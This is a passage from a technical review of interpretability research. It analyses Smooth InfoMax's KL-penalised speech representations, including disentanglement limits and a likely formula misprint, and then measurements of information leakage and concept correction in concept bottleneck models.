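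$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln \sigma_i^2 - 1\right)$$

A dimension avoids this penalty completely only if $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$ for every input, which makes it pure noise. To carry information, its mean has to vary with the input, and less noise makes that variation easier to detect. Both changes increase the penalty. Suppose a dimension has $\sigma_i = 0.1$ and its means have a variance of 0.99, so its samples have a total variance of 1. Its average penalty is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, which is also the amount of information it carries about the input if the means follow a normal distribution. The penalty therefore works like the compression term in a variational information bottleneck, with β setting how heavily information is penalized.

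### Why the penalty might help a reader

Denoodt and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the space should be smooth. First, the space around the origin should have few gaps, because the noise spreads each input over a region instead of a point and the penalty pulls all the regions towards the origin. Second, small movements in the space should produce small changes in what the vectors represent. A module has to pick out the correct future vector from anywhere in an input's region, so neighbouring points should get similar scores. A decoder trained on these points should also turn them into similar sounds.

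If both conjectures hold, a person can study a stage by changing one of its numbers slightly, decoding the result and listening to it. Without the constraint, the altered vector may land in a gap in the decoder's training data, and the sound may be meaningless.

For disentanglement, they rely on earlier work on β-VAEs, according to which a penalty towards independent Gaussians encourages each dimension to capture a different property. This argument is less secure than it looks, because a standard normal distribution has no preferred axes. The contrastive term has none either. If $Q$ rotates the vectors, the module can replace its weight matrix $W$ with $QWQ^\top$, and every score stays the same:

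$$(Qz_{t+k})^\top (QWQ^\top)(Qz_t) = z_{t+k}^\top W z_t$$

Only the requirement that the noise be independent across dimensions can favour particular axes. If two dimensions have different noise levels, rotating them makes their noise correlated, which the module cannot produce. Dimensions with equal noise levels can still be rotated freely. At best, this requirement separates directions by how precisely the module encodes them, and those directions may not correspond to vowels or speakers.

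### How many dimensions carry the sound

The experiments used two sets of recordings. One contains 851 synthetic files of 640 milliseconds each, all in the same voice and at a constant tone. Each file is a three-syllable nonsense word, such as "gi-ga-bu", built from a list of nine syllables. That allows 729 words, so identifying one takes at most 9.5 bits. The other set is the 100 hours of LibriSpeech recordings that Löwe and colleagues had used. The network had three convolutional modules with the penalty and an ordinary GRU on top.

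The main test measures how many dimensions a researcher has to change to turn one sound into another. A separately trained decoder converts a frozen module's vectors back into sound. The researchers encode a starting sound and a target sound, then rank the dimensions by how much the two representations differ on average over time. They copy the target's values for the top $N$ dimensions into the starting representation, decode the mixture and compare it with the decoded target. An error of 0% means the mixture sounds exactly like the decoded target, and 100% means the change had no effect.

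Errors remained with 64 of the 512 dimensions changed. The end-to-end results appear only in the 2024 version of the paper.

| Module | Synthetic, end to end | Synthetic, Greedy InfoMax | Synthetic, Smooth InfoMax | LibriSpeech, Greedy InfoMax | LibriSpeech, Smooth InfoMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.68% | 82.35% | 17.96% | 58.02% | 10.62% |
| 2 | 74.39% | 77.80% | 20.98% | 67.02% | 32.47% |
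| 3 | 82.18% | 81.09% | 27.96% | 65.68% | 52.02% |

If all 512 dimensions contributed equally, changing 64 would leave an error of 87.5%. On the synthetic speech, Greedy InfoMax is close to that, while Smooth InfoMax concentrates most of the sound in a small part of the vector. Smooth InfoMax's advantage is smaller on LibriSpeech, especially in the third module, but even there Greedy InfoMax needs between 128 and 256 dimensions to match what Smooth InfoMax achieves with 64.

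A second test examined the weights of linear classifiers trained to identify the vowel and the speaker from each module's output. With Smooth InfoMax, more of the weights were close to zero, which suggests that the classifiers relied on fewer dimensions.

### An apparent misprint in the error formula

The paper defines the error as

$$\delta = \frac{\text{MAE}\big(D(z_{\text{target}}),\, D(z_{\text{mix}})\big)}{\text{MAE}\big(D(z_{\text{start}}),\, D(z_{\text{mix}})\big)}$$

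where $D$ is the decoder and MAE is the mean absolute difference between two signals. The stated range is 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the change had no effect. But if the change has no effect, the mixture sounds the same as the start, the denominator is zero and $\delta$ has no finite value. If the mixture has moved a fraction $c$ of the way from start to target in a straight line, the formula gives $(1-c)/c$. That equals 1 when the mixture is already halfway there.

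The 2024 version and the conference preprint contain the same formula, but in the earlier text Denoodt and colleagues describe the denominator as the maximum achievable error. That description would fit the distance between the decoded start and the decoded target. With that distance as the denominator, $\delta$ equals $1-c$ and has the stated range.

The reported numbers also suggest that the formula is misprinted. For the first Greedy InfoMax module on synthetic speech, the error is 99.32% with two dimensions changed and 82.35% with 64. Under the printed formula, changing two dimensions would move the sound halfway to the target, and changing 62 more would bring it only 55% of the way. With the corrected denominator, the two dimensions move it less than 1% of the way, which is close to what they would contribute if all dimensions contributed equally. The ranking of the networks is probably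 the same under either formula, since both $(1-c)/c$ and $1-c$ fall as $c$ rises.

The two versions also report different training settings for the decoders. The earlier one lists 200 passes through the data in batches of 64, and the later one lists 50 passes in batches of 8. Yet their synthetic results are identical to two decimal places. The later settings may apply only to LibriSpeech, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know whether they do.

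### What the constraint costs

Smooth InfoMax was slightly less accurate at the top of the network and much less accurate near the bottom:

| Linear classifier | Greedy InfoMax | Smooth InfoMax |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, module 1 | 88.29% | 68.36% |
| Speaker, module 2 | 97.83% | 91.76% |
| Speaker, module 3 | 98.56% | 94.32% |
| Speaker, whole network | 98.60% | 96.02% |
| Speech sound, whole network | 61.80% | 60.22% |
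| Vowel, whole network | 95.24% | 92.58% |
| Syllable, whole network | 50.00% | 44.53% |

In the first module, the error rate for identifying speakers rose from 11.7% to 31.6%. This is also the module where Smooth InfoMax did best on the reconstruction test. The constraint made the representation more compact but the speaker harder to decode, so whether it became more readable depends on the measure. The β-VAE showed a similar conflict in Ridgeway and Mozer's tests.

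The loss of accuracy also weakens the evidence from the classifier weights. A classifier may have few large weights because the information is concentrated, or because the classifier failed to find some of it. Denoodt and colleagues caution that conclusions from the weights depend on the classifiers' accuracy.

They set β to 0.001 on LibriSpeech to protect performance, and to 0.01 on the synthetic speech, the highest value that did not turn the modules' outputs into pure noise. The advantage may therefore be smaller on LibriSpeech both because the penalty was weaker and because the speech is more complex.

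### The gain comes from the constraint

Greedy InfoMax and Smooth InfoMax both divide the network into modules and block gradients between them, so this division cannot explain the difference between the two methods. The difference comes from the extra layers for $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the random noise and the penalty, which Smooth InfoMax adds as a package. Setting β to zero would remove the penalty and keep the new architecture, but the paper reports no results for that version.

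Comparing Greedy InfoMax with the end-to-end network gives a rough test of the effect of dividing a network into separately trained modules. With 64 dimensions changed, their errors were within four percentage points of each other in every module, and neither was consistently lower. With 256 changed, Greedy InfoMax had errors of 24.33% in the first module and 31.76% in the third, compared with 54.10% and 44.30% for the end-to-end network, but it did slightly worse in the second. Gradient isolation may therefore concentrate information a little in some layers, but this evidence comes from one small dataset with a single voice. Smooth InfoMax's errors with 256 dimensions changed were between 5% and 8%.

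In the first module, the end-to-end network did better than Greedy InfoMax on classifier weights, with more of them near zero. But its classifier identified only 70.31% of vowels, compared with 95.94% for Greedy InfoMax, so the comparison means little.

Denoodt and colleagues say the constraint can also be added to end-to-end networks, and they give a toy example with images. Isolated modules are still a convenient place for the penalty because each already has its own loss.

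### Dimensions that the penalty switches off

A representation can score well on the reconstruction test without being disentangled. Suppose 510 of the 512 dimensions are noise and the other two store $(a+b,\ a-b)$, where $a$ is the speaker and $b$ the vowel. Changing those two dimensions can then turn any sound into any other, so the score is excellent even though both dimensions mix speaker and vowel. Conversely, a representation would score worse if ten dimensions all stored the vowel, even though those dimensions would be redundant but not entangled.

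The penalty is known to switch dimensions off. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes how the penalty pushes dimensions with a weak signal towards $\sigma_i = 1$ while those with a strong signal stay active. In the extreme case, known as posterior collapse, the representation carries no information about the input. Researchers call partial collapse the polarised regime. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018), an approximation that assumes this regime stayed within 3% of the true KL term for more than 90% of training on each of five datasets.

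Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, distinguish active dimensions, passive ones that carry little or no information, and mixed ones that are active for some inputs and passive for others. They identify active dimensions by the entropy of the mean $\mu_i$ across the data, which is low if $\mu_i$ hardly changes between inputs. In a β-VAE trained on photographs of toys, a small group of dimensions had high entropy and the rest had entropy close to zero.

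The Smooth InfoMax results are consistent with such a split. In the first module on synthetic speech, changing eight dimensions reduced the error to 37.42%. Changing eight more reduced it to 29.45%, and it then fell slowly as the remaining dimensions were added. The penalty was also as strong as it could be without complete collapse. It had therefore probably nearly switched off many dimensions, but the test cannot confirm this.

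Measuring the share of active units would be an easy, direct check. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) uses this standard measure, which counts a dimension as active if its average output for each input has a variance above 0.01 across test inputs. The Smooth InfoMax paper doesn't report it. Its histograms show that the activations of selected dimensions follow a bell curve, but samples from a switched-off dimension would too, since they are standard normal noise.

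Switching dimensions off still helps a reader, who has fewer to examine, but it may hide useful information. When Clapham and colleagues trained classifiers on the dimensions with the highest entropy, adding passive dimensions hardly changed accuracy. After they rescaled all dimensions to a similar size, adding the passive ones gave small but consistent gains, so those dimensions still contained some information at a very small scale. In Smooth InfoMax, the noise would probably hide such weak signals from the next module, even if a probe could find them in the means.

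Clapham and colleagues also warn that a strong penalty can suppress real properties of the data along with noise. Consonants may be an example. The Smooth InfoMax decoder reproduced vowels correctly, but its consonants were often unclear or wrong. Most of this problem probably comes from the contrastive loss, which favours longer sounds. Even without the penalty, Greedy InfoMax identified only half of the syllables. Adding the penalty lowered accuracy by another 5.5 percentage points.

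Principal component analysis (PCA) can also concentrate a representation, by rotating a trained network's vectors so that as much of their variance as possible falls on the first few axes. Denoodt and colleagues counted only the original dimensions of Greedy InfoMax. If Greedy InfoMax's information already lies along a few directions, rotating its vectors could provide part of the same benefit without retraining the network or losing accuracy.

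### Disentanglement without labels

Denoodt and colleagues did not apply a standard disentanglement score, such as modularity, although they knew the vowels and consonants in their synthetic speech. They considered the disentangling effect of β-VAEs well established and cited earlier studies. One of these, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), is much less encouraging than the citation suggests, because in it Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that learning disentangled representations from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions.

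Their theorem concerns data generated from two or more independent factors $z$. It shows that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, but every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$. For two independent standard normal factors, one such function is a rotation by 45 degrees:

$$f(z_1, z_2) = \left(\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

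The two new numbers are also independent and standard normal. A model built on them can generate the same data as one built on the originals, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone which pair is the true one. A learning method that recovers one pair therefore mixes together the two numbers in the other. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* points out that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. But the assumptions have to fit both the model and the data.

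Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, covering six variants of the VAE, six penalty strengths, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Differences between seeds were often large enough for a model with a poor setting to outscore one with a good setting.

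They also could not find a reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and the size of the KL penalty were poor guides. When settings chosen for one score on one dataset were used with a different score and dataset, they did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time. A favourable result from one trained network would therefore not establish that Smooth InfoMax disentangles. The Smooth InfoMax paper reports reconstruction errors without any measure of variation between seeds.

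As Locatello and colleagues increased the penalty, the dimensions of the sampled vectors generally became less correlated, but the dimensions of the means became more correlated. Most studies use the means as the representation. A Smooth InfoMax module passes on samples, so someone who studied its means to avoid the noise might find more correlation between dimensions than the penalty would lead them to expect.

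The theorem does not settle the case against Smooth InfoMax because it assumes that the learner sees only separate observations, whereas Smooth InfoMax learns from the order of sounds in time. Locatello and colleagues list temporal structure among the promising ways around the problem, but the benefit depends on how a method uses time. Smooth InfoMax's contrastive score stays the same under any rotation of the vectors, so the prediction task does not determine which directions should become separate dimensions.

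### No test with listeners

The evidence that people would find these representations easier to interpret is indirect. As evidence of smoothness, Denoodt and colleagues encoded the sounds "bidi" and "baga", moved from one representation to the other in steps, and decoded each step. The decoded signal changed gradually, and people can hear it in an online demonstration. But the paper includes no matching sequence for Greedy InfoMax, so the example cannot show that the constraint made the change smooth.

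Denoodt and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder can add detail to what a listener hears that isn't in the representation. The decoder is also separate from the network, so changing a dimension and listening to the decoder's output does not show whether the later modules use that dimension.

The synthetic speech would suit a listening test, because its vowels and consonants are known. Listeners could hear the sound as one dimension changes and say which property changed, without knowing which network produced it. Researchers could then compare the networks by how often listeners agreed and how well their descriptions predicted the effect of the same change on new words.

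## Measurements of what passes through a layer of named concepts

The dimensions in Smooth InfoMax have no names, so a person still has to work out what each one represents. Each number in a concept bottleneck model's interface has a name before training starts, such as "black wings" for a bird or "bone spurs" for an X-ray. The name describes the information the number should contain, and researchers have developed ways to measure what else it contains.

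### From input to concepts to label

The model has two stages. A concept encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into a score $\hat c_i$ for each of $k$ concepts, usually the probability that the concept is present. A label predictor $f$, often a weighted sum, then predicts the label from these scores. Training requires examples that people have annotated with the true concepts $c$ and the label $y$.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced three ways to train such a model in 2020. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write them in terms of a concept loss $L_c$ and a label loss $L_y$:

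$$\text{independent:}\quad g^* = \arg\min_g L_c(g(x),c), \qquad f^* = \arg\min_f L_y(f(c),y)$$

$$\text{sequential:}\quad g^* = \arg\min_g L_c(g(x),c), \qquad f^* = \arg\min_f L_y(f(g^*(x)),y)$$

$$\text{joint:}\quad g^*,f^* = \arg\min_{g,f}\left[\lambda L_c(g(x),c) + L_y(f(g(x)),y)\right]$$

Independent and sequential training adjust the encoder using only its error on the concepts. The predictor learns from the true concepts in independent training and from the encoder's scores in sequential training. Joint training also uses the error on the label to adjust the encoder, and λ sets the weight of the concept error. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary end-to-end network.

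With these regimes, training can change the division while the concept labels stay the same. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies for the two extremes, independent and joint training. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs with annotated physical attributes, both gave 95.6% concept accuracy, but species accuracy was 63.9% with independent training and 70.8% with joint training. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, both gave 97.9% concept accuracy, and class accuracy was 85.2% with independent training and 87.6% with joint training.

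Isolating the encoder therefore did not make the scores more accurate, and joint training produced better answers from scores that appeared equally accurate. Part of the difference may come from the predictor learning to compensate for the encoder's mistakes. Another part probably comes from information in the scores that is unrelated to the concepts they are named after.

### A perfect score that hides the answer

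Suppose a model has one concept, "black wings", and its score takes only four values, all equally common:

| Score | True concept | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | absent | 0 |
| 0.2 | absent | 1 |
| 0.8 | present | 0 |
| 0.9 | present | 1 |

Thresholding the score at 0.5 gives the right concept every time. The concept carries 0 bits about the label, because each label is equally common whether or not the wings are black. The score carries 1 bit, which is enough to determine the label. A person who checks the concept predictions would find no errors but would be mistaken about why the model gives its answers.

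A linear predictor could not use the hidden bit from this score alone, because the label alternates along the scale, but it could with the help of a redundant concept. If a second score $s_2$ is exactly 1 when the wings are black and exactly 0 when they are not, then $10(s_1 - 0.7s_2) - 1$ equals the label. A linear predictor is therefore only a partial safeguard against leakage.

The problem becomes visible when a person corrects the concepts, which is one of the main reasons to build such a model. Some models pass on each concept's score from before the sigmoid function converts it into a probability. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would require a score of minus or plus infinity, so researchers usually set the score to its 5th percentile for "absent" and its 95th for "present", as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025)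 explains.

In the example above, these percentiles correspond to scores of 0.1 and 0.9. If a user confirms that the wings are black when the score is 0.8, the score moves to 0.9 and the predicted label changes from 0 to 1, although the model had already predicted the concept correctly. If users confirmed every concept, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

Parisini and colleagues describe a medical version of this problem. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that doctors extract from a biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread elsewhere. If the model encodes signs of spread in the tumour-grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

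### Two kinds of leakage and two ways to measure them

Parisini and colleagues distinguish concept-task leakage, in which a score carries extra information about the label, from inter-concept leakage, in which it carries extra information about another concept. The conditions are

$$I(\hat c_i; y) > I(c_i; y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat c_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j), \quad j \neq i$$

The subtraction matters because true concepts are often related to the label and to each other. The indices in the second condition must differ because if $j$ were equal to $i$, the right side would be the concept's entropy, $I(c_i;c_i) = H(c_i)$, which is the most information any score can carry about the concept.

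Their demonstration uses two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is 1 if at least one concept is present. As they lowered the weight on concept prediction, the scores for the first concept came to resemble the label more than the concept. Suppose the concepts are independent and each is present half the time. The first concept then carries 0.31 bits about the label and none about the second concept. If its score exactly copied the label, the score would carry 0.81 bits about the label and 0.31 about the second concept. That is 0.50 bits of concept-task leakage and 0.31 bits of inter-concept leakage, yet the score would still predict the first concept correctly 75% of the time.

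Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, treat all the concepts together and ask what the scores say about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts:

$$I(y;\hat c\,|\,c) = H(y|c) - H(y|\hat c, c)$$

They estimate this by conditional probing, with the true concepts as the baseline. One classifier predicts the label from the concepts alone, and a second also receives the scores.

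For a single concept, the chain rule connects the two approaches:

$$I(\hat c; y) - I(c; y) = I(y;\hat c\,|\,c) - I(y; c\,|\,\hat c)$$

The last term is the label information that the true concept has but the score lacks. It is zero in the black-wings example, so both measures give 1 bit. With a poor concept detector, this term can cancel some or all of a leak in the subtraction on the left, but the conditional measure still includes the leak.

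The conditional measure can also detect leakage that is missed when each score is examined separately. Let the label be the exclusive-or of a second concept and an unnamed bit $b$, with $b$ encoded in the finer values of the first concept's score. Neither score alone carries information about the label or the other concept, so both kinds of leakage defined by Parisini and colleagues are zero. Together the scores determine the label, which the true concepts cannot do, and the conditional measure is 1 bit.

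### How reliable the measures are

Parisini and colleagues validated their scores by testing whether the scores predict how a model's accuracy changes when people correct its concepts. They report that the scores predicted these changes well, and much better than two earlier measures, the oracle and niche impurity scores. They trace leakage to four main causes: an incomplete list of concepts, weak concept supervision, concept representations with too much capacity, and a label predictor of the wrong form.

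Makonnen and colleagues used simulated data in which they could control leakage. Some input features determined the true concepts, while others affected only the scores and the label. Moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage, and the estimated leakage fell in nearly all settings, which covered 500 to 10,000 examples and 50 or 200 concepts. The measure also gave the results they expected in preliminary tests on jointly trained models with different values of λ.

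This checks only the direction of the estimate, not its size. The size depended on the classifier, and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most stable of the three tested. Estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. In the smallest setting, some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. That can happen when the second classifier has extra inputs and too little data to learn which of them to ignore. Leakage figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even if they use the same formula.

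Researchers also disagree about whether rounding the scores to 0 or 1 prevents leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that an independently trained model with rounded scores has no leakage by definition. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found leakage even with rounded scores, though less of it. Both can be right, because rounded scores can still leak information through their errors. If an encoder wrongly detects black wings mostly in one species, the error is a clue to the species. A predictor trained on the encoder's output can learn to use that clue, but one trained only on true concepts can't, because its training data contains no such errors.

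### Four designs on the same task

Newer models often replace the single score with something richer. In a concept embedding model, the encoder computes two vectors for each concept, $v_i^+$ for "present" and $v_i^-$ for "absent", along with a score $\hat c_i$ that mixes them:

$$v_i = \hat c_i\,v_i^+ + (1-\hat c_i)\,v_i^-$$

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors. To correct a concept, a person sets its score to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. Training includes random corrections so the predictor learns to respond to them. But both vectors come from the image and can hold much more than one yes-or-no fact. Parisini and colleagues conclude that this extra information about the label is the main reason for the design's high accuracy. They also find leakage between concepts.

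In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) compared four designs on pictures of fictional robots. Features such as the mouth, feet and knees determine which of two types a robot belongs to, and the researchers know the exact rule. The four designs were a plain model, a concept embedding model, a probabilistic model that represents concepts as Gaussian variables, and an energy-based model that learns concept detection and label prediction together.

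They computed both leakage scores using Parisini and colleagues' method. In a separate test, they "corrected" each model with its own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept is predicted to be present or absent, so any loss of accuracy must come from replacing the finer representation. The accuracy figures below are changes in percentage points on the robots selected for correction.

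| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Corrected with own answers | Corrected with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The energy-based model predicts the label directly from the image and uses the concepts only when someone corrects one. Its measured leakage is almost zero, but that score describes concepts the model normally bypasses, so a person who reads them learns little about where the answer came from.

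The plain model has the opposite mismatch. Its scores contain some extra information about the label, but its predictor works with yes-or-no concepts, and rounding the scores does not reduce its accuracy.

The leakage scores come from a single training run, so the small gap between the two leakiest designs may not be meaningful. The test with the model's own answers is also limited, because the researchers mostly corrected concepts the model was unsure about. Rounding a score of 0.55 up to 1 removes uncertainty about the concept as well as any hidden clue to the label.

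### Correcting concepts at test time

On the robots, corrections could make the plain model more accurate than an ordinary undivided network, which scored 88%. With the concepts from the true rule, at most one perfect correction per robot raised the plain model's accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%. Correcting every concept on the selected robots added only another 0.2 points.

The gain depends on who makes the corrections. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised accuracy to 88.6% with one correction per robot, but only to 86.0% when correcting all the concepts. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time lowered accuracy slightly. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, which was too hard to see in the image. This was the concept for which the concept model most often needed a correction. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped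 only the two correctors' answers about knees, the correctors' effects on accuracy were swapped too.

In these experiments the concepts came from people or from the known rule. To save on annotation, some developers have another model choose or label the concepts, and leakage did serious damage in this setting. A "label-free" model takes its concept scores from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text. On robots with concepts written by a language model, the label-free model lost 7.8 points whether it was corrected with the truth or with its own answers, so the concepts' names had little to do with its accuracy.

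The same thing happened with real photographs. On 25 bird species from CUB, correcting every concept lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% and raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. This comparison comes from one run, but a dataset of skin lesions gave a similar result over several runs. With doctors' concepts, corrections raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. With label-free concepts, accuracy fell from 69.7% to about 60% after a few corrections and recovered to 68.8% once all were correct.

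A sensible-looking constraint on the predictor can remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on the "knees" concept to be zero or positive, although its true value was negative. This improved accuracy before corrections, since the model stopped using a concept it could not detect. It also cut the gain from correcting every concept from about 8 points to 1 or 2, because correcting "knees" no longer affected the answer.

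### A bottleneck on each concept

Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary concept bottleneck models have no bottleneck in the information-theoretic sense. Training requires the component $z_j$ to predict concept $c_j$ but does not prevent it from also encoding the rest of the input. Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, penalises $I(z_j; x\,|\,c_j)$, the information the component holds about the input beyond the true value of its concept.

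The component becomes a Gaussian whose mean $f_j(x)$ comes from the encoder. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls it towards another Gaussian centred on +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Both have a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty reduces to a squared distance:

$$D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(f_j(x),1)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\pm 3,1)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_j(x) \mp 3\big)^2$$

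Suppose the encoder hides a bit by setting the mean to either 2.5 or 3.5 when the concept is present. This adds a penalty of 0.125 nats per input, and the noise obscures most of the difference between the two means, so at most 0.16 bits get through. The target also gives a principled value for corrections, since a person who marks the concept as present can set the component to +3 without estimating percentiles.

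Smooth InfoMax uses a similar Gaussian penalty but pulls every dimension towards zero, so noise and compression leave the choice of axes largely open. Here the labels determine the axes, because the Gaussian's centre depends on a labelled concept and lies on an axis reserved for it. Rotating the representation would therefore increase the penalty.

If the penalty reached zero for every concept, the conditional leakage measure would be zero too, because each component would depend only on its concept and independent noise. The penalty cannot reach zero when the input leaves the concept uncertain. If a photograph is blurred, an encoder should give "black wings" an intermediate value to reflect the uncertainty, but the penalty treats this as unwanted information. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models are easier to interpret and to correct than the alternatives they tested.

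Galliamov and colleagues penalise all the information that the concepts $C$ hold about the input $X$, not only the excess. With $Z$ for the features from which the model computes the concepts, they maximise

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\,I(X;C)$$

One version of their method uses an estimate of $I(X;C)$ as a penalty, and the other replaces the terms with bounds. They applied both versions to existing designs, including hard models, which round their scores, and soft models, which do not. The table gives class accuracy.

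| Design | CUB: original | CUB: bound | CUB: estimate | AwA2: original | AwA2: bound | AwA2: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, independent | 64.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 83.6% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Soft, joint | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| Embeddings trained for correction | 75.9% | 77.8% | 77.3% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Concepts predicted in sequence | 76.1% | 77.7% | 77.4% | 88.4% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
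| No concepts | 91.9% | – | – | 89.3% | – | – |

According to the paper's summary, the penalised models consistently outperform the originals. That holds on CUB, but the results on AwA2 are mixed, and concept accuracy there mostly fell, by up to 1.3 points. On a third dataset, aPY, the soft joint model improved from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, nearly matching the 86.6% of a network without concepts.

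Leakage usually raises class accuracy, so higher accuracy alone is not a sign of less leakage. Galliamov and colleagues separately report lower leakage and more reliable corrections. The version based on bounds calls for some caution. In its printed formula, β appears only in a factor of $1-\beta$ on the concept part of the loss, so a larger β gives concept prediction less weight relative to label prediction, and Parisini and colleagues list weak concept supervision among the causes of leakage.

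### When the list of concepts is incomplete

When the concepts fully determine the label, leakage gives a model no advantage that better concept detection wouldn't. Checking a completed Sudoku is such a task, because a board is valid exactly when all 27 rows, columns and blocks contain each digit once. Skirzyński and colleagues let each model pass boards to a person, but required 99% accuracy on the boards it classified itself. A plain concept model classified 79.8% of the boards without help, compared with 2.6% for an undivided network. The division probably made this task easier, since the model could learn the individual rules separately from how they combine.

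Few real concept lists are complete. For example, it is hard to recognise a reptile without the concept "scales". Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary when the list is incomplete. If $I(Y;X|C)$ is positive, the input contains information about the label that a representation of the concepts cannot include without leakage, so a model that prevents leakage has to be less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga also led the work that introduced concept embedding models, which leak by design.

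He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part $\bar C_i$ that corrections change and a remainder $R_i$. All the remainders together, $R$, should supply what the list lacks, and $\bar C_i$ should contain what is useful about the concept itself:

$$I(Y;R\,|\,C) \approx I(Y;X\,|\,C), \qquad I(Y;\bar C_i\,|\,R_i,\hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i\,|\,C_{-i})$$

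The subscript $-i$ means all the concepts except the $i$th. In the black-wings example, the hidden label bit would move from the score to a separate number. A person could then confirm or correct the score for black wings without changing the bit.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. The term measures the error in the predicted label when all the concept scores are replaced with their true values and the remaining information is left in place. The predictor therefore has to use the corrected concepts and the leaked information together. He proves that, under standard assumptions, minimising this term satisfies the first condition. For the second, he relies on the hypothesis that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that keeping each concept in one place is simpler than spreading it out.

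He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 concepts. One model had 500 additional unlabelled units beside the concepts and used the new term, and the other was an independently trained model without the extra units:

| Measure | 500 extra units | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept detection (area under the ROC curve) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a score ranks an example with the concept above one without it. Large models of this kind barely responded to corrections on the incomplete list of concepts until Espinosa Zarlenga added the new term, after which corrections improved their answers.

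The model with extra units learned the same concept labels but did not have to pass everything through them. This makes it close to the control that the first section called for to separate the effect of division from that of supervision. Both models detected concepts almost equally well, so the readable scores came from the labels and not from the strict bottleneck. The strict bottleneck adds a guarantee that only the concept scores affect the answer.

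Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that this guarantee makes a model more interpretable. For each species, he listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two runs of the concepts-only model. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.01. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in a similar way. However, the lists omit 500 smaller influences that may add up, and most of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably comes through them.

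He also argues that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the prediction with the correct answer. If a model without leakage mistakes one gull for another because it lacks the concept "leg colour", it has still based its prediction entirely on scores a person can read. A leaky model may name the gull correctly, but for partly hidden reasons. The better choice depends on whether the user mainly needs a correct answer or a way to check how the model reached it.

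Information missing from the concept list can also leak through without being useful. Skirzyński and colleagues left the broad distinction between pointy and flat feet off the list and tested the model on robots with unfamiliar feet. A probe trained on such robots recovered the distinction from the concept embeddings with 99% accuracy, but when the probe was trained on familiar feet, its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones ranged from 30% to 90% in four runs. The embeddings contained the information, but in a form that the model's own predictor, which had also learned from familiar feet, hardly used.

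### Dividing concepts into sub-concepts

Another response to an incomplete list is to split broad concepts into sub-concepts, as hierarchical concept models do. For example, "pointy feet" might contain "pointy square" and "pointy rounded". If annotators name the hidden bit in the black-wings example and add it to the list, the conditional measure falls from 1 bit to 0 without any change in the score, because the bit counted as leakage only while the list had no name for it. The score would still mix two properties, so correcting one could still disturb the other.

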